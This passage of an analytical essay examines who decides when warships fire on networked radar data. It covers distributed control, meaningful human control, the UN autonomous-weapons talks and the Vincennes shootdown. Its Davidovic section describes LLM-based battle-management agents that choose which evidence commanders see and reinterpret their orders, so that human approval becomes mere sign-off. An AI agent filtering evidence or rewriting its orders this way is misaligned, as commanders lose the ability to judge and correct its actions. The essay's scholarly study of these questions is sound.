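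The pilot flies to the area and typically does not see the compound because of the weather. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. Where the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to radio for permission. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyze whether the attack is lawful. Ekelhof compiled this case largely from interviews to show what a routine mission is like.

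Campaigners would ask whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. Ekelhof thinks the answer could be argued either way, and would rather ask whether the military organization as a whole controls its critical decisions. The post calls this "distributed control", meaning control spread over many people, and sometimes technologies, at different stages of the process.

The pilot's position is a lot like that of a tactical action officer firing on a remote track. Neither sees the target, and both trust what other people did earlier. But in the pilot's case, analysts had studied the compound and a commander had approved an attack on it. Nobody in the carrier group's case had studied the object before the radar aircraft detected it, and staff had approved only a description that the object happened to fit.

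Ekelhof also discusses "dynamic" targeting, against targets that turn up unexpectedly. The pilot's role in keeping these attacks lawful may be very different, but Ekelhof holds that control is still distributed. That seems right, but people who have approved a description have less control over an attack than people who have approved a target. If the compound turned out to be a hospital, investigators could find the people who checked it and ask what went wrong. If a ship shot down a mislabeled airliner, they might find that everyone had done their own part reasonably well.

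### Command in place of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose asking for meaningful human command instead of control. They think "control" suggests one operator supervising a machine and ready to step in, an arrangement that loses much of the speed that made the machine worth having. Their model is mission command, which dates back to the Prussian army and in which leaders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. The commander states an intent and sets limits, and a person or a machine acts within them. Accountability then rests more on the whole unit, with its training and norms, than on one operator's ability to intervene.

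Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it for something closer to CEC's rules. In Devitt's version, people would authorize well-bounded actions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients leave directives about their future medical care.

The 2026 proposal uses the example of an imaginary robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander orders it to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command working properly, because the vehicle kept to the commander's purpose when it could not keep to the exact order.

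This is a worrying model for a missile ship, because a commander can object to a detour while the vehicle is still on it, but approval is useless after a missile has hit an aircraft. The vehicle also had a clear purpose to guide it, saving the soldier, whereas "protect the carrier" doesn't help a computer work out whether an unidentified aircraft is a threat. The proposal does describe fairly well how an air defense commander already works, by setting "weapons tight" and letting the ships act within that limit. But shared accountability is hard to reconcile with the Navy's rule, which Filler relies on, that a commanding officer's responsibility is absolute.

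### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict supports the idea that planners share in the decision. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the duty as part of customary law too, which binds states outside the treaty. A separate paragraph of the article covers operations at sea and in the air. It requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, which lawyers usually read as slightly less demanding than everything feasible.

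Sari examines when people must do this verification if a weapon finds its own targets within a category that its operators have set. By Sari's account, the ICRC holds that they must finish before they activate the weapon. Sari thinks they can't, because nobody can complete verification until there is a particular object to examine. Verification involves gathering information, judging how reliable it is, determining whether the object is a lawful target, and establishing which particular object is under attack.

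Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but the same tasks arise when a ship fires on another unit's data. In the imaginary carrier group, planners arranged for the information by stationing the radar aircraft. CEC handles part of judging reliability by weighting the radars. Commanders and lawyers settled in advance that enemy aircraft attacking the group are lawful targets, but none of them could establish beforehand that this track belonged to such an aircraft. The Vincennes crew got this kind of identification wrong.

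If Sari is right, the staff and the tactical action officer both have duties, because the staff helped to plan the attack, at least in a loose sense, and the officer decided upon it. Sari notes that an operator who picks out one specific target must verify it before launching. Article 57 does not require the officer to do this with the ship's own radar. The officer could have someone interrogate the aircraft again, call the unit that has it on radar, or check it against the flight schedule. How much of this is feasible depends on the time left, and against a sea-skimming missile there may be time for almost none of it.

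### What the UN talks say about networks

Diplomats in Geneva have spent years on the related question of when a weapon counts as acting without a human. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems works under a treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons. On 4 September 2026, it adopted by consensus a report that sets out elements of a possible agreement. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

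That wording does not require the components to be on one ship. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination". Sari argues in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the change matters. Under the older wording, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording could cover a network in which one unit finds the target, another validates it and another fires, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next.

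The chair of the talks maintained that the new words mean the same as the old ones, but Sari doubts this. The change in wording may make little difference for engage on remote, because the firing ship needs the other unit's radar to guide the missile. Even the older wording would arguably have covered both units.

The condition about human intervention is harder to apply because the description depends on what a system can do, even though an officer orders the launch in an ordinary networked shot, which looks like intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put on record, shortly before the group adopted the report, that neither a system's primary function nor the purpose of its design matters. A networked combat system that can also fire automatically might then count as an autonomous weapon even when officers order every shot. A network that could only make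 recommendations would probably not count. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that an earlier draft did not cover AI systems that only help people choose targets.

The chair also explained that a system still fits the description if people specify a category of target in advance and the system picks out the members. It does not fit if people have identified a particular formation themselves, much as in the Pentagon's directive. The staff officer who drew the airway therefore would not count as a human intervening in the attack, which is a difficulty for the view that such people decide.

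Planning is still a large part of the talks. In the 2025 draft, the group provisionally agreed that states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by restricting the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Commenting on the July 2026 draft, the ICRC (2026) defended a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Türkiye stated for the record that references to control should not mean constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

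The September report creates no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though the report did not reflect all the progress states had made. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to develop new rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story that The News International carried. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

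### The objection that planning comes too early

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, call control at the planning stage too permissive. They mainly criticize the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, and they cite Ekelhof's 2018 article in connection with it. They accept that planning can provide much of the control needed for a target like the F-16's compound, as long as an operator confirms that nothing relevant has changed. They find it "largely unhelpful" for targets that turn up unexpectedly, and dangerous where civilians are present. They argue that a state can't fulfill its duty to take care of civilians if none of its people can influence the attack once it is under way.

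They want human control to stop a malfunction from killing civilians, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to take a life. The carrier group's staff could be accountable for their rule, and they are moral agents. But they can't catch a malfunction, because they finished their work days earlier.

By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose each target, though a program could suggest options. They would relax this for systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases with people in them. They would let Phalanx, an automatic gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles, select and engage targets by itself as long as a person supervised it and could veto its choices. They would not accept an unsupervised system that ran on preset goals, however carefully people had written the rules.

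Wood (2026) lists Amoroso and Tamburrini among those demanding meaningful human control, and answers that setting limits and target parameters in advance can amount to such control, even if nobody can intervene later. Wood compares a weapon set up this way to an office thermostat that its owner can adjust only early in the morning. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and the room is too cold for him, the owner has failed him, perhaps out of forgetfulness, but the thermostat was under the owner's control all along. Wood calls such machines "will-extending" because they carry out what their user wanted, unlike machines to which the user hands over the willing itself.

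This is a good reply to the claim that control requires someone to be watching. If the carrier group's staff forgot that airliners sometimes leave their airways, they made a mistake with something they controlled, and it would be odd for them to blame the computer. The reply doesn't address the worry about malfunctions, because someone who can stop a faulty weapon protects people whom a well-written rule wouldn't.

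The carrier group's rule also differs from the thermostat in that several people contributed to it, while the thermostat has one owner, who chose the temperature and knows why. The intelligence officer may have accepted a limit of 450 knots, which many airliners exceed, because airliners would be inside the airway. The staff officer may have drawn the airway narrowly because the speed limit would screen out any strays. Each would have reasonably relied on the other. If the aircraft was an airliner with a broken transponder, flying around a thunderstorm, the rule labeled it an enemy. Nobody who worked on the rule would have wanted that, so it is hard to see whose will the missile extended.

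## The view that approving an uncheckable track is not deciding

The carrier group's staff never wanted to shoot at an airliner, and the tactical action officer could not test the label that their rule produced, so perhaps nobody decided to fire on that aircraft. The Navy can find out who gave the order. But on this view, an order to fire is a judgment only if the officer could have learned something that would have led to a different order. An officer who fires whenever a symbol turns hostile, with no way to find out whether the symbol is right, only signs off on the shot, much as a notary signs a will without deciding who inherits the house.

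### The commander in the Chinese Room

*Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (Hew, 2017) argues for this view in detail. Hew, a researcher in Australia's defense department, asks how a command system's design could stop a commander from being a moral agent, meaning someone who can deserve praise or blame for an action.

Hew begins with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man called John sits in a closed room with baskets of cards marked with Chinese symbols. Cards come in through a slot, and John looks them up in an English rulebook that tells him which cards to send out through another slot. With a good enough rulebook, his answers make perfect sense to a Chinese reader outside, but John doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running the right program would not be enough to give a computer a mind, since John does everything the computer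 does and still understands no Chinese.

Hew then puts a commander in John's place. The room becomes the combat information center, the incoming cards become the symbols on the display, and the output slot becomes the control panel. A commander could follow a rule such as "if this shape moves inside that circle, set the flag to true" without considering what the symbols stand for. Few commanders would consult a written rulebook in a battle, but Hew thinks the same is true if they have memorized the rules, and even more clearly so if they follow them out of habit. Hew's first condition is therefore that a commander must handle information as meaning, and not only as symbols, to be a moral agent. Hew argues that if John could deserve blame for his output, so could a thermostat or a mousetrap.

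This step is too strong. John doesn't understand Chinese, but he has a mind, and if someone told him that one of the cards launched a missile, he could refuse to send it out. A tactical action officer already knows what the firing key does. An officer who turns it by rote is still a moral agent, and quite possibly a reckless one. The view requires only the weaker conclusion that such an officer has not judged whether this particular aircraft is an enemy.

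Hew compares the first condition with Aristotle's account of compulsion, in which the cause of an act lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it. John contributed nothing to the rulebook, but a captain who wrote the ship's battle orders contributed to the rules the crew applies. The captain therefore seems less like John than an officer who applies identification rules sent from another ship does.

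### What Hew requires of the sensors

The second condition concerns truth and depends on a distinction between two kinds of sensor. Some extend a person's own senses. A video camera, for example, shows its operator roughly what a person standing in its place would see. Others infer that an object exists and what its properties are. Hew's main example is radar, where an algorithm has to infer from a cluster of echoes that something is there. The symbols on a ship's display represent these inferences, which can be wrong.

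A commander who works from such symbols must therefore be able to confirm that they are true. Hew requires some means of checking that the sensor works and that the crew is using it in a way known, with high confidence, to give correct results. The commander doesn't need an independent look at every target. If the crew uses the sensor in unusual atmospheric conditions, for instance, someone should already have cleared that use through modeling, simulation or trials. Hew calls this requirement necessary but possibly insufficient.

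Aristotle thought it right to punish people for what they did in ignorance if they could have known better with care, as with a drunk who could have stayed sober. On Hew's reading, a commander who can check the sensors but doesn't has chosen to be ignorant and is accountable for that choice. If the designers provided no way to check, they have taken away the commander's moral agency.

When a captain fires using another unit's data, this condition applies to a radar that the captain's own crew doesn't maintain or operate. The captain would need a way to learn that the distant radar is working and that its operators are using it properly. Whether the captain can learn this depends partly on what the ship's displays show about the sensors behind a track.

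### How the crew of the Vincennes misread an airliner

Hew tests the argument on the Vincennes, whose missiles killed all 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The investigators could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes, which recorded the computer's second-by-second data on the airliner and most operators' button presses.

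The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. When it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared, the cruiser was already firing at Iranian gunboats. One of the cruiser's two guns then jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell across the combat information center. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat. In that time, the crew made or may have made three errors, over the aircraft's IFF reply, its track number and its altitude.

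The crew apparently took a parked military aircraft's IFF reply for the airliner's because of the equipment's design and the way an operator used it. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's symbol as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved toward the ship, but the area that the IFF set was interrogating stayed near Bandar Abbas, because the operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric layers carried radio signals unusually far that day, so a reply from the airport could have reached the ship. The data link played no part in this. The computer's file on the airliner only ever contained its civilian code, and another operator who interrogated the aircraft again got only a civilian reply.

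The second error involved Link 11. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reconstructs it partly from interviews with Rogers. Each ship on the link had its own block of track numbers, so that no two aircraft would share one. The Vincennes labeled the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking it and reported it as 4131, a number from outside the frigate's block. The cruiser's Aegis computer correctly matched both numbers to one aircraft. It then kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the crew.

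The destroyer USS Spruance then happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6, an American attack plane over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed that track into the link that the Vincennes was using. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" According to Dotterway, an operator typed the four digits instead of selecting the approaching symbol on the screen. The computer returned data for the A-6, which was descending and gaining speed. The mix-up happened because the ships on the link had mishandled the numbers and the computer had changed one without alerting anyone, but also because two people used an old number without noticing.

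The tapes partly support this account. In the same minute, one console selected track 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 11,900 feet. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the link because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but that doesn't exclude confusion over 4474. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy's history office, accepted the track-number explanation in 2018.

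The third error was the belief that the aircraft was diving. On the tapes, it climbed steadily from takeoff until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. The altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who managed the track reports, began calling out that it was descending, eventually shouting. Others in the room also remembered a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

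Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused range with altitude on the readout, or had called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes. A medical team added that under stress, people who expect an attack may unconsciously distort what they see to fit that expectation. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so anyone who wanted it had to look down at a small panel of figures on a console.

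Dotterway disputes the emphasis on stress and argues that several of the crew were seeing the A-6's figures. The statistical part of this argument is weak. Dotterway removed the recollections that agreed with the tapes, along with two that seemed out of place, and found that the rest formed a neat descending line. But removing the memories of a climb nearly guarantees that the rest will describe a descent. The crew also remembered the diving aircraft as within about 25 miles, but anyone who read the A-6's full entry would have seen a range of 110. The first report of a dive could still have come from the recycled number, and tense people in a noisy room could then have repeated it.

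The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought it probably had not settled the issue, because an unidentified aircraft was heading straight for the ship, ignoring warnings, in the middle of a battle. He thought the same of the F-14 label, since Rogers would have had to treat an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft the same way. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

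### What Hew could not diagnose

Hew expected to find that the design of the combat information center had made the captain and crew process symbols without meaning. This proved nearly impossible to establish because it would require knowing what was going on in other people's heads, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of other minds. Hew therefore does not conclude that Rogers had lost his moral agency.

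Hew reaches a more limited finding about how information passed between people and machines. Someone who knows what an aircraft is doing passes that knowledge on as a code or number, which the next person or machine has to turn back into knowledge. Rogers presumably used "4474" to mean the aircraft coming toward the ship, but the operator who typed it treated it as digits. Similarly, the crew linked the IFF reply to the airliner's symbol because the two were side by side on the display. Hew thinks people may act like John for short periods without meaning to, even if they understand their work the rest of the time.

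Rogers's behavior doesn't fit well with the view that he merely signed off on the track. His air warfare adviser asked to engage at 20 miles, and Rogers had already told his superior that he intended to. He held off because the ship had picked up none of the radar signals an F-14 might send out. When an officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. These actions suggest that he was thinking about what the aircraft might be, although he reached the wrong conclusion.

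The case is also a poor example of an uncheckable track. The cruiser's own radar had the airliner's true altitude, and Crist wrote that a quick look at the console would have shown the adviser that the airliner was climbing. The adviser trusted the reports instead and passed them on. Rogers did not usually read the console figures either, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it. The people in charge could have checked the altitude, so under Hew's second condition they are accountable for not doing so. Crowe thought that unfair, since nobody can "double check every piece of data" in the heat of battle.

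An officer who fires on remote data could be worse off than Rogers, because a second look at a composite track will not reveal an error in it.

If a system does deprive a commander of moral agency, responsibility might pass to the people who designed, approved or built it, but Hew knows of no established way to divide responsibility among them. Hew adds that philosophers can give reasons to deny that someone was a moral agent but have no agreed test for confirming that someone was. The argument can therefore cast doubt on whether a captain really decided, but it doesn't show what a real decision would require.

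### What campaigners mean by meaningful control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons reached a similar position through a different argument. Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group reasoned from two cases that it expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer cues them to, with no real awareness of what is going on. If the second case is also unacceptable, then having a human in the process isn't enough, and the human's control has to meet some standard.

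Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 described that standard in a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They asked for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. They said users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the setting, and people should be able to judge and act in time and intervene if necessary. They also asked for a real standard of accountability.

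Accountability is the easiest of these demands for a networked shot to meet, because the Navy holds the captain responsible whatever the captain knew. Reliability can be tested, and CEC did well in its trials. The demand for accurate information is harder to meet. A tactical action officer may know precisely where the target is but very little about why the computer has labeled it an enemy. This is close to Hew's worry, but Roff and Moyes treat the officer's understanding as one part of a system of control that also operates before and after an attack, so for them a weakness at the console doesn't by itself show that control is lacking.

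In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts used public sources to catalog the automated functions of 28 air defense systems, then examined several cases in which crews had shot down the wrong aircraft, including Flight 655. They found that as computers took over tracking and ranking targets, operators went from doing this work to supervising it, often without the time or the understanding to question the computer's output. Governments could say that a human still made the final decision, but that human's control over specific engagements had often become minimal. Bode and Watts argue that militaries made this arrangement normal by practicing it, without any open debate about whether it was acceptable.

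They would require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, to know enough about the situation outside, and to be able to scrutinize the system's output. The first and third requirements are stricter than Hew's, because a person can confirm that a radar works without knowing how the software classifies what it detects.

The study shows that the problem is common enough to take seriously, but it can't show how common it is. A list of a system's features doesn't show how its crew uses them, and mistaken shootdowns are a skewed sample because the news seldom covers operators who look at a doubtful track and hold fire.

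Bode's later work, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), describes agency as distributed between people and machines along a spectrum, with some arrangements leaving more room for human choice than others. This suggests that the officer who approves a track may have decided a little, a less absolute conclusion than "nobody decides".

### A minimum of human agency

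In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) notes that governments and scholars disagree about how much human judgment a weapon needs and where it belongs in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. As a minimum for all these standards, Davidovic argues that human judgment must be a key part of explaining and justifying what happened, whatever the right amount is. If someone asks why the missile hit this target instead of another, the answer has to include a person's reasoning, not just the fact that someone had to press the button for it to launch.

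Davidovic applies this test to agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, when they combine battlefield data. Such an agent could decide for itself which sensor to trust, when to send a drone for another look, and when to consult a human. If a radar measured a truck's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera measured 38, the agent could conclude from the context that both readings came from the same truck. It could also reinterpret a commander's order as conditions changed. Davidovic thinks these abilities make the agents attractive to armed forces and remove human judgment from the explanation. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for developing agents for battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution".

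Davidovic argues that even if a human approves the strike, this final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" when an agent has chosen which evidence to include and which to leave out. Davidovic gives the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor brings charges. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, an innocent person faces trial mainly because of what the officer included and left out.

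Davidovic is more sympathetic to two other replies. The first is that people design and test these agents in advance. Davidovic accepts that a human need not decide at every step, but an agent that keeps rewriting its own plan can end up so far from its designers' intentions that those intentions no longer explain what it does. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow so much processing in real time without a second AI system, and the humans would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether the target was an enemy.

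The prosecutor example explains well why the mistake happened. It is less convincing about who decided, because most people would still say that the prosecutor decided to bring charges, based on evidence that somebody else had distorted. An officer who fires on a bad track could be in the same position.

The argument also applies less directly to CEC than to the agents Davidovic has in mind. CEC applies fixed rules, so in the imaginary carrier group a staff officer's reasons for drawing the airway where it was would help to explain the shot. Human judgment therefore explains much of the shot, even if hardly any of that judgment is the tactical action officer's. A shot could meet Davidovic's minimum even if the person who ordered it contributed almost nothing, so meeting the minimum is compatible with the claim that this person only signed. If a navy replaced the fixed rules with an agent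 that chose its own, the staff officer's judgment might no longer help to explain the shot either.

### Whether the standard rules out anyone who uses radar

Captains have fought by radar since the Second World War. If people could decide only on the basis of inferences they had personally tested, no captain in that time would have decided to fire on a distant aircraft. Air traffic controllers and pilots flying through cloud would not be making decisions either. A definition of deciding that excludes so many people is probably wrong.

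Heller (2023) raises the related objection that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealized soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Decades of psychological research show that people in combat are not like this. The Vincennes crew had a working radar and the correct altitude on their consoles, but fear and expectation still led them to the wrong conclusion. Many mistakes could therefore remain even if every track were checkable.

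Hew's narrower condition does avoid the objection about radar. It requires a way to confirm that the sensor works and that people are using it properly, and navies routinely provide one. The crew of the Vincennes ran performance tests on the ship's radar every week. A pilot in cloud can compare one altimeter with another. Under this condition, most people who rely on instruments remain moral agents. The exceptions are those given an instrument with no way to tell whether it is broken.

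But the condition avoids the objection by giving up much of what the view was meant to prove. Crews can test a radar days before a battle, but a successful test doesn't show whether a later track belongs to an airliner. An officer could satisfy Hew's second condition and still have no way to tell that a track has been misidentified, which is the error that matters here. Technicians and engineers would also do most of the checking beforehand, which fits the view that many people decide in advance.

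If the radar is on another ship, the firing ship's captain can't test it in person and has to accept a report that it is working. If such a report is good enough, Hew's condition requires well-founded trust, much like a surgeon's trust in a pathologist. If it isn't, captains would fail the condition even aboard their own ships, because they depend on technicians there too. The first reading is more reasonable. Under it, the charge that approval is a mere signature applies only to shots in which the officer knows nothing about the state of the sensors and can't reach anyone who does, or applies the label by rote.

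Critics of Searle's Chinese Room argument have long replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. Ships that share a picture might likewise understand together what one of them doesn't, but that need not make them any safer. Aboard the Sides, Commander David Carlson had pointed a missile radar at the aircraft to provoke a reaction, but it didn't react. He saw that it was climbing gradually and giving off no signals typical of an F-14. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* says that it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner, but he didn't pass this on because he assumed that the cruiser's more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture.

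## The view that the team and its equipment decide together

Carlson had the right answer and Rogers had the authority to fire, but they were on different ships and the answer never reached Rogers. It seems natural to call this a joint failure of the two crews. On the fourth view, successful shots are joint too, because a crew and its instruments decide together. Asking which person decided is like asking which player won a football match, when the team won it even though everybody knows who scored the goal.

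The idea comes from distributed cognition, the study of thinking as something a group and its instruments can do together. The best-known account is Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Hutchins, an anthropologist at a US Navy research center, began the project in 1984 intending to study how individuals think at work, but decided after a first period at sea to study the ship's navigation team instead.

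### How a navigation team finds its ship

Near land, the crew of a Navy ship of that time had to mark the ship's position on a chart every few minutes, which took about five people. Blomberg summarizes the routine in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*. Two sailors called bearing takers each point a telescopic sight at a landmark, such as a lighthouse, and read its direction off a scale. They telephone the numbers to a third sailor, who logs them. A fourth, the plotter, draws a line on the chart for each landmark. If a lighthouse lies at 040 degrees from the ship, the ship is somewhere on a line running from the lighthouse at 220 degrees. The ship is where this line crosses the line from the second landmark.

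Hutchins wrote, in a passage that Blomberg quotes, that "each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it," but the steps, done in the right order, give the ship's position. Hutchins calls this sequence a computation. Information about the ship's surroundings passes from the sight to the telephone, the log and the chart, changing form each time, and no one person does all the work. Some contributors aren't aboard, such as the surveyors who located the lighthouse long before the ship sailed. The plotter relies on their result whenever the team uses the chart.

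For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed teams like this aboard several ships and recorded some of them. The sailors made surprisingly many mistakes, but the teams corrected virtually all of them, so the finished positions showed almost no sign of error. The teams were more reliable than the people in them, which is good evidence that a group can have abilities its members lack.

The teams managed this partly through geometry. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the plotter uses three, which cross in a small triangle when the bearings are good. An error of one degree on a landmark five nautical miles away moves its line by about 160 meters, which usually makes the triangle larger, so the plotter can tell that something is wrong without seeing the landmark. Sailors start out taking bearings and move on to plotting later, so the plotter has done the job that produced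 the error and can often guess its cause. People also overhear each other's mistakes. Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watches how well the others do the calculation and takes no part in it.

A bearing taker may think of a bearing as only three digits, much like John handling symbols in the Chinese Room. This does little harm, because the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction. A team can therefore get the meaning right even if some of its members handle symbols by rote.

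### From a position to a launch order

The same method can describe a networked shot. A radar on an aircraft turns an echo into a measurement. The network combines it with other measurements into a composite track, and a rule labels the track. A console aboard a destroyer displays the label as a symbol, an operator reports the symbol aloud, and the tactical action officer gives an order based on the report. No one person aboard worked out that an enemy aircraft was 60 miles away and within range of the ship's missiles, just as no one person on the navigation team worked out the ship's position.

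But finding a ship's position is a different job from choosing where it should go. Seifert and Hutchins describe the navigation team as supporting the decisions of the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movement. So in Hutchins's own example, the team calculates the position and one officer chooses the course. If air defense works the same way, the team establishes what the aircraft is and an officer decides whether to shoot at it. This would be the view that the captain decides, with a fuller account of where the captain's information comes from.

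A defender of the fourth view still has to show either that the team also shares the choice, or that little choice remains once the team has decided what the aircraft is.

### Who recognized and who chose aboard warships

Some evidence suggests that the crew has little left to choose. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 concerned what was happening rather than what to do about it. The operators either matched what they saw to a familiar pattern or built a story to explain it. When they did choose an action, they compared several options only 5 percent of the time. In a related analysis by the same researchers, commanders chose 94 percent of their actions by recognizing which tactics the rules of engagement called for.

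An officer who has recognized an attack, then, usually knows at once how to respond. If recognizing the attack is most of the decision, everyone who shaped that recognition had a large part in the decision, including the operator who reported the track and the staff who wrote the rule that labeled it. But the researchers interviewed people about their own decisions, and people tend to describe what they themselves saw and did, so the interviews can't show how much of the recognition came from someone else.

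A better test keeps the people the same and changes the equipment. The Navy did this in a simulator, as part of a research program on tactical decision making under stress that the Vincennes shootdown prompted. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers in earlier tests had made mistakes much like those aboard the Vincennes. The officers recalled track 7003 as 7033, confused climbing with descending, and remembered one aircraft's actions as another's. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

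The researchers designed a display to help with these weaknesses. It drew each aircraft's altitude and range over time, so that nobody had to remember them. It also listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. Eight expert teams, each centered on a captain and a tactical action officer, defended a single ship in crowded coastal waters. Each team ran four scenarios, two with the new display and two without.

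With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario, though not in the late part. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They did not warn more aircraft or point more fire-control radars at them, so the display does not seem to have made the teams more aggressive in general.

The experiment shows that equipment can change what officers notice and when they act, but not that equipment helps to decide. A new pair of glasses can also change what someone does without taking part in the decision. In the experiment, about 40 percent of the messages passed between the captain and the tactical action officer, and another 35 percent between the tactical action officer and the rest of the team. The tactical action officer therefore sent or received about three-quarters of the messages.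 But the experiment could hardly have found that anyone other than the captain and the tactical action officer decided, because Morrison and colleagues assumed from the start that these two were the decision makers and meant the display to leave as much of the decision with them as possible.

In *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006), Stanton, Stewart and colleagues started from the opposite assumption, that knowledge of the situation is held by the whole system. In their firefighting example, a handheld meter detects toxic gas. The firefighter carrying it reads the level, recognizes the danger and pauses in a doorway. The commander outside sees the pause and orders the crew back to its vehicles. The meter, the firefighter and the commander each have only part of the information, and the commander never sees the reading.

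To study a warship in this way, the researchers went to a shore simulator of a Royal Navy Type 23 frigate's operations room (the British term for a CIC). An observer sat behind one of two warfare officers, plugged into the officer's console, and recorded radio messages, conversations, gestures and written notes. One officer handled an air threat, and the other handled threats from ships and submarines. The researchers also interviewed an expert about the decisions. From the answers they drew a network of 64 "knowledge objects", things that somebody or something in the room has to know about, such as range, weapons and intent. Twelve of these had at least five links to others. Ten of the twelve mattered when the crew engaged a target, but only five mattered when it identified one. Intelligence mattered only during planning, before the mission.

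Stanton and colleagues claim that the system as a whole holds all the relevant knowledge and that each individual has a different view of it. Their network can't establish this, because it shows the ideal collection of knowledge for a mission, not what anyone in the room knew at a particular moment. They chose to treat the system as the thing that is aware. The decision-making they observed was more conventional, with most information passing through the two warfare officers, who ranked the threats and assigned weapons to them while the captain oversaw the room.

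All three studies looked at the crew of one ship, so none of them shows that several ships on a network behave like one team, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Seifert and Hutchins argue that to catch an error, a person needs access to it, knowledge of how the work should go, and attention to spare. People on a ship's bridge get much of this by standing near each other. CEC shares radar measurements between ships, but it doesn't let one crew overhear another's doubts. The plotter on a bridge has done the bearing taker's job, but a tactical action officer has probably never done the job of an operator aboard the radar aircraft. Being on the same ship doesn't ensure that people catch errors either. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg failed to catch one another's mistakes before the ship shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

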